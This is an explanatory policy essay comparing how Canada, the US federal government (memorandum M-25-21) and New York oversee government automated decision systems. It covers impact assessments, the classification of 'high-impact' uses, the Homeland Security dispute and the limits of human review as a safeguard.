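Canadian departments have published few impact assessments. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, listed seven from that department. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* found 18 across the whole government.

Canada's public register of federal government AI covers more than 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early experiments to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that few had completed impact assessments. They also cite a separate study of 303 automated tools, of which only about 12 (4%) had a public assessment.

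The other departments didn't necessarily break the rules. The directive doesn't apply to experiments, to most systems from before April 2020, or to software that plays no part in decisions about people. About 44% of the systems in the register were still in development, and many of the others are office tools for searching or translating documents. But the register fields that Das and colleagues list don't include whether the directive applies, so an outsider can't easily tell how many assessments are missing.

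The register also contains little information about the people who use the systems. Departments designed about 86% of them for their own employees, yet the entries rarely explain how those employees are trained or how they check the results. One border agency tool searches 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry includes almost no detail on how officers review the flags, and a reader can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or leads to a mandatory search.

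The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) included better compliance and a way to verify it among its goals. It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how a system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would publish an overview each year. Officials would still vouch for their own systems, but the secretariat would know which systems were about to launch and who had vouched for them.

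### High-impact AI under US memorandum M-25-21

In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, divides federal uses of AI into two categories, high-impact and not high-impact, whereas Canada has four levels. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

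Agencies have to do the following for high-impact AI:

- Test it before deployment under conditions close to real use.
- Assess its impact, including its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on rights.
- Monitor its performance and any harm after launch.
- Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage its risks.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a way to intervene.
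- Give people affected by a decision a chance to have a person review it and to appeal, where appropriate.
- Seek feedback from users and the public.

The list includes both system examination and output review, which would involve both technical staff and administrators. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Reports of compliance cover only the uses that an agency has labelled high-impact. An agency that applied the label to three systems and tested all three could report full compliance, even if it had wrongly left out thirty others.

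Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use of AI. The officer must conclude in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency reports waivers to the Office of Management and Budget. Exceptions make sense, for instance when switching off a flawed safety system would be more dangerous than keeping it. But chief AI officers are also supposed to promote the use of AI in their agencies, so they may be too willing to accept that a test is an obstacle. In Canada, by contrast, the riskiest systems need approval from ministers outside the department.

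The memorandum applies only to federal agencies' use of AI, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would not have covered Colorado's 900 wrong rules, because they were in a state system and people wrote them.

### The dispute over Homeland Security

Whether a system is labelled high-impact depends partly on what counts as "a principal basis" for a decision. Critics accuse the Department of Homeland Security, which handles border control and immigration enforcement, of avoiding the label by pointing out that its employees review the outputs. The department holds that a person who reviews an output and then decides is exercising their own judgment, so the output is not a principal basis for the decision.

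This position is reasonable for some tools. If an officer uses one sentence of a machine-translated document alongside ten other pieces of evidence, the translation is probably not a principal basis for her decision. But under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memorandum also says "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so an output can qualify even if the officer relies on other evidence too.

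A hypothetical example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same tool. Suppose a model scores 100,000 visitors for the likelihood that they have overstayed their visas, and officers visit the homes of the 500 with the highest scores. An officer checks a person's documents before making an arrest, so the department can fairly say that the officer made the decision to arrest. But officers would not have gone to that person's home without the score, so it was a principal basis for the visit, whether or not it was one for the arrest. An unexpected visit from immigration officers has a significant effect on a family even if everyone's papers are in order.

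An agency should therefore classify a tool by the first action it leads to that affects someone, which may come well before the final decision. The Canadian guide comes close to this by treating the launch of an investigation into a person's conduct as an administrative decision in itself. But Canada's rules also have a gap, because they exempt national security systems and only encourage departments to apply the directive to them as far as they can.

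The department could settle part of the argument with figures on how often officers act on the scores. If officers act on 490 of the 500 highest scores and on almost nobody else, their review changes little. The department has a better case that the review matters if officers read each file first and visit only 60 homes.

### New York's LOADinG Act

New York's governor signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act in December 2024. As enacted, it barred state agencies from using automated decision-making for public benefits, or where it would affect people's rights, safety or welfare, without ongoing, meaningful human review.

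The Act defined that review as oversight and control of the process by people who understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, are trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. A case officer who can refuse or approve a claim but does not know how often the fraud score is wrong would not have met this definition.

The Act also required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using a system and at least every two years afterwards, with tests for accuracy, bias and security. If the tests found discriminatory or biased results, the agency had to stop using the system. The Act required both this assessment and a reviewer, so adding a reviewer didn't exempt an agency from the assessment.

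Amendments in early 2025 removed the human review requirement and the impact assessments. The remaining duties mainly concern disclosure and jobs. Agencies must publish information about their automated tools for employment decisions, the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems, and agencies may not use AI to displace public employees or weaken their rights under collective agreements. A benefit claimant can learn from the inventory that a system exists, but not whether anyone has tested it. The employment protections help the case officer more than the claimant.

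### When adding a reviewer removes the duty to test

The Homeland Security dispute shows that if human review can take a system out of the high-impact category, an agency can add a reviewer and drop the testing without first showing that the reviewer catches mistakes. Experiments and field studies suggest that many reviewers miss a large share of them. European data protection law creates a similar incentive by applying its strictest rules only to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

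Suppose again that the benefits office's fraud model proposes to refuse all 5,000 flagged claims, of which 4,400 are honest. The office will wrongly refuse 440 people if case officers correct 90% of the wrong proposals, and 2,640 if they correct 40%. It can't know which figure is closer without testing how well its officers catch errors, but classifying the model as low-impact would have let it skip that testing. The classification would therefore rest on an assumption that the office no longer had to check. Reviewing files one at a time also wouldn't reveal Fault C, the higher rate of false flags for people born abroad.

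Agencies can fairly object to testing every tool. Hundreds of the tools in Canada's register help employees search, draft or translate, and fully assessing each one would take staff away from more important systems. Agencies might also have less reason to fund reviews by officials if those reviews were never given any weight.

But an agency can save effort without counting untested review as a safeguard, by classifying each use according to what would happen to a person if an error went unnoticed. A bad translation of a canteen menu would do no harm, so that use needs almost no testing. A bad summary of an asylum interview could send someone back to be tortured, so that use needs a lot of testing, even though an official reads the output in both cases.

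Canada's directive requires a human decision at Levels III and IV in addition to the outside review, and involving a human doesn't take a system out of scope at any level. But its scoring gives a little credit for human control. In the employment insurance assessment, the department earned two mitigation points because staff could override the system and one because it logged overrides. Those points count towards the 15% deduction whether or not staff ever override anything correctly.

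It would be better to give that credit only after the agency has measured how well its reviewers do, for example by planting errors for them to find. The credit should then reduce later checks, not the first test. The Canadian immigration department does a modest version of this for its work permit system. It produces quality statistics every week and may switch to every two weeks or every month if the results are good after three months. A new version of the software, or a much heavier caseload for the officers, should restart the three-month period.
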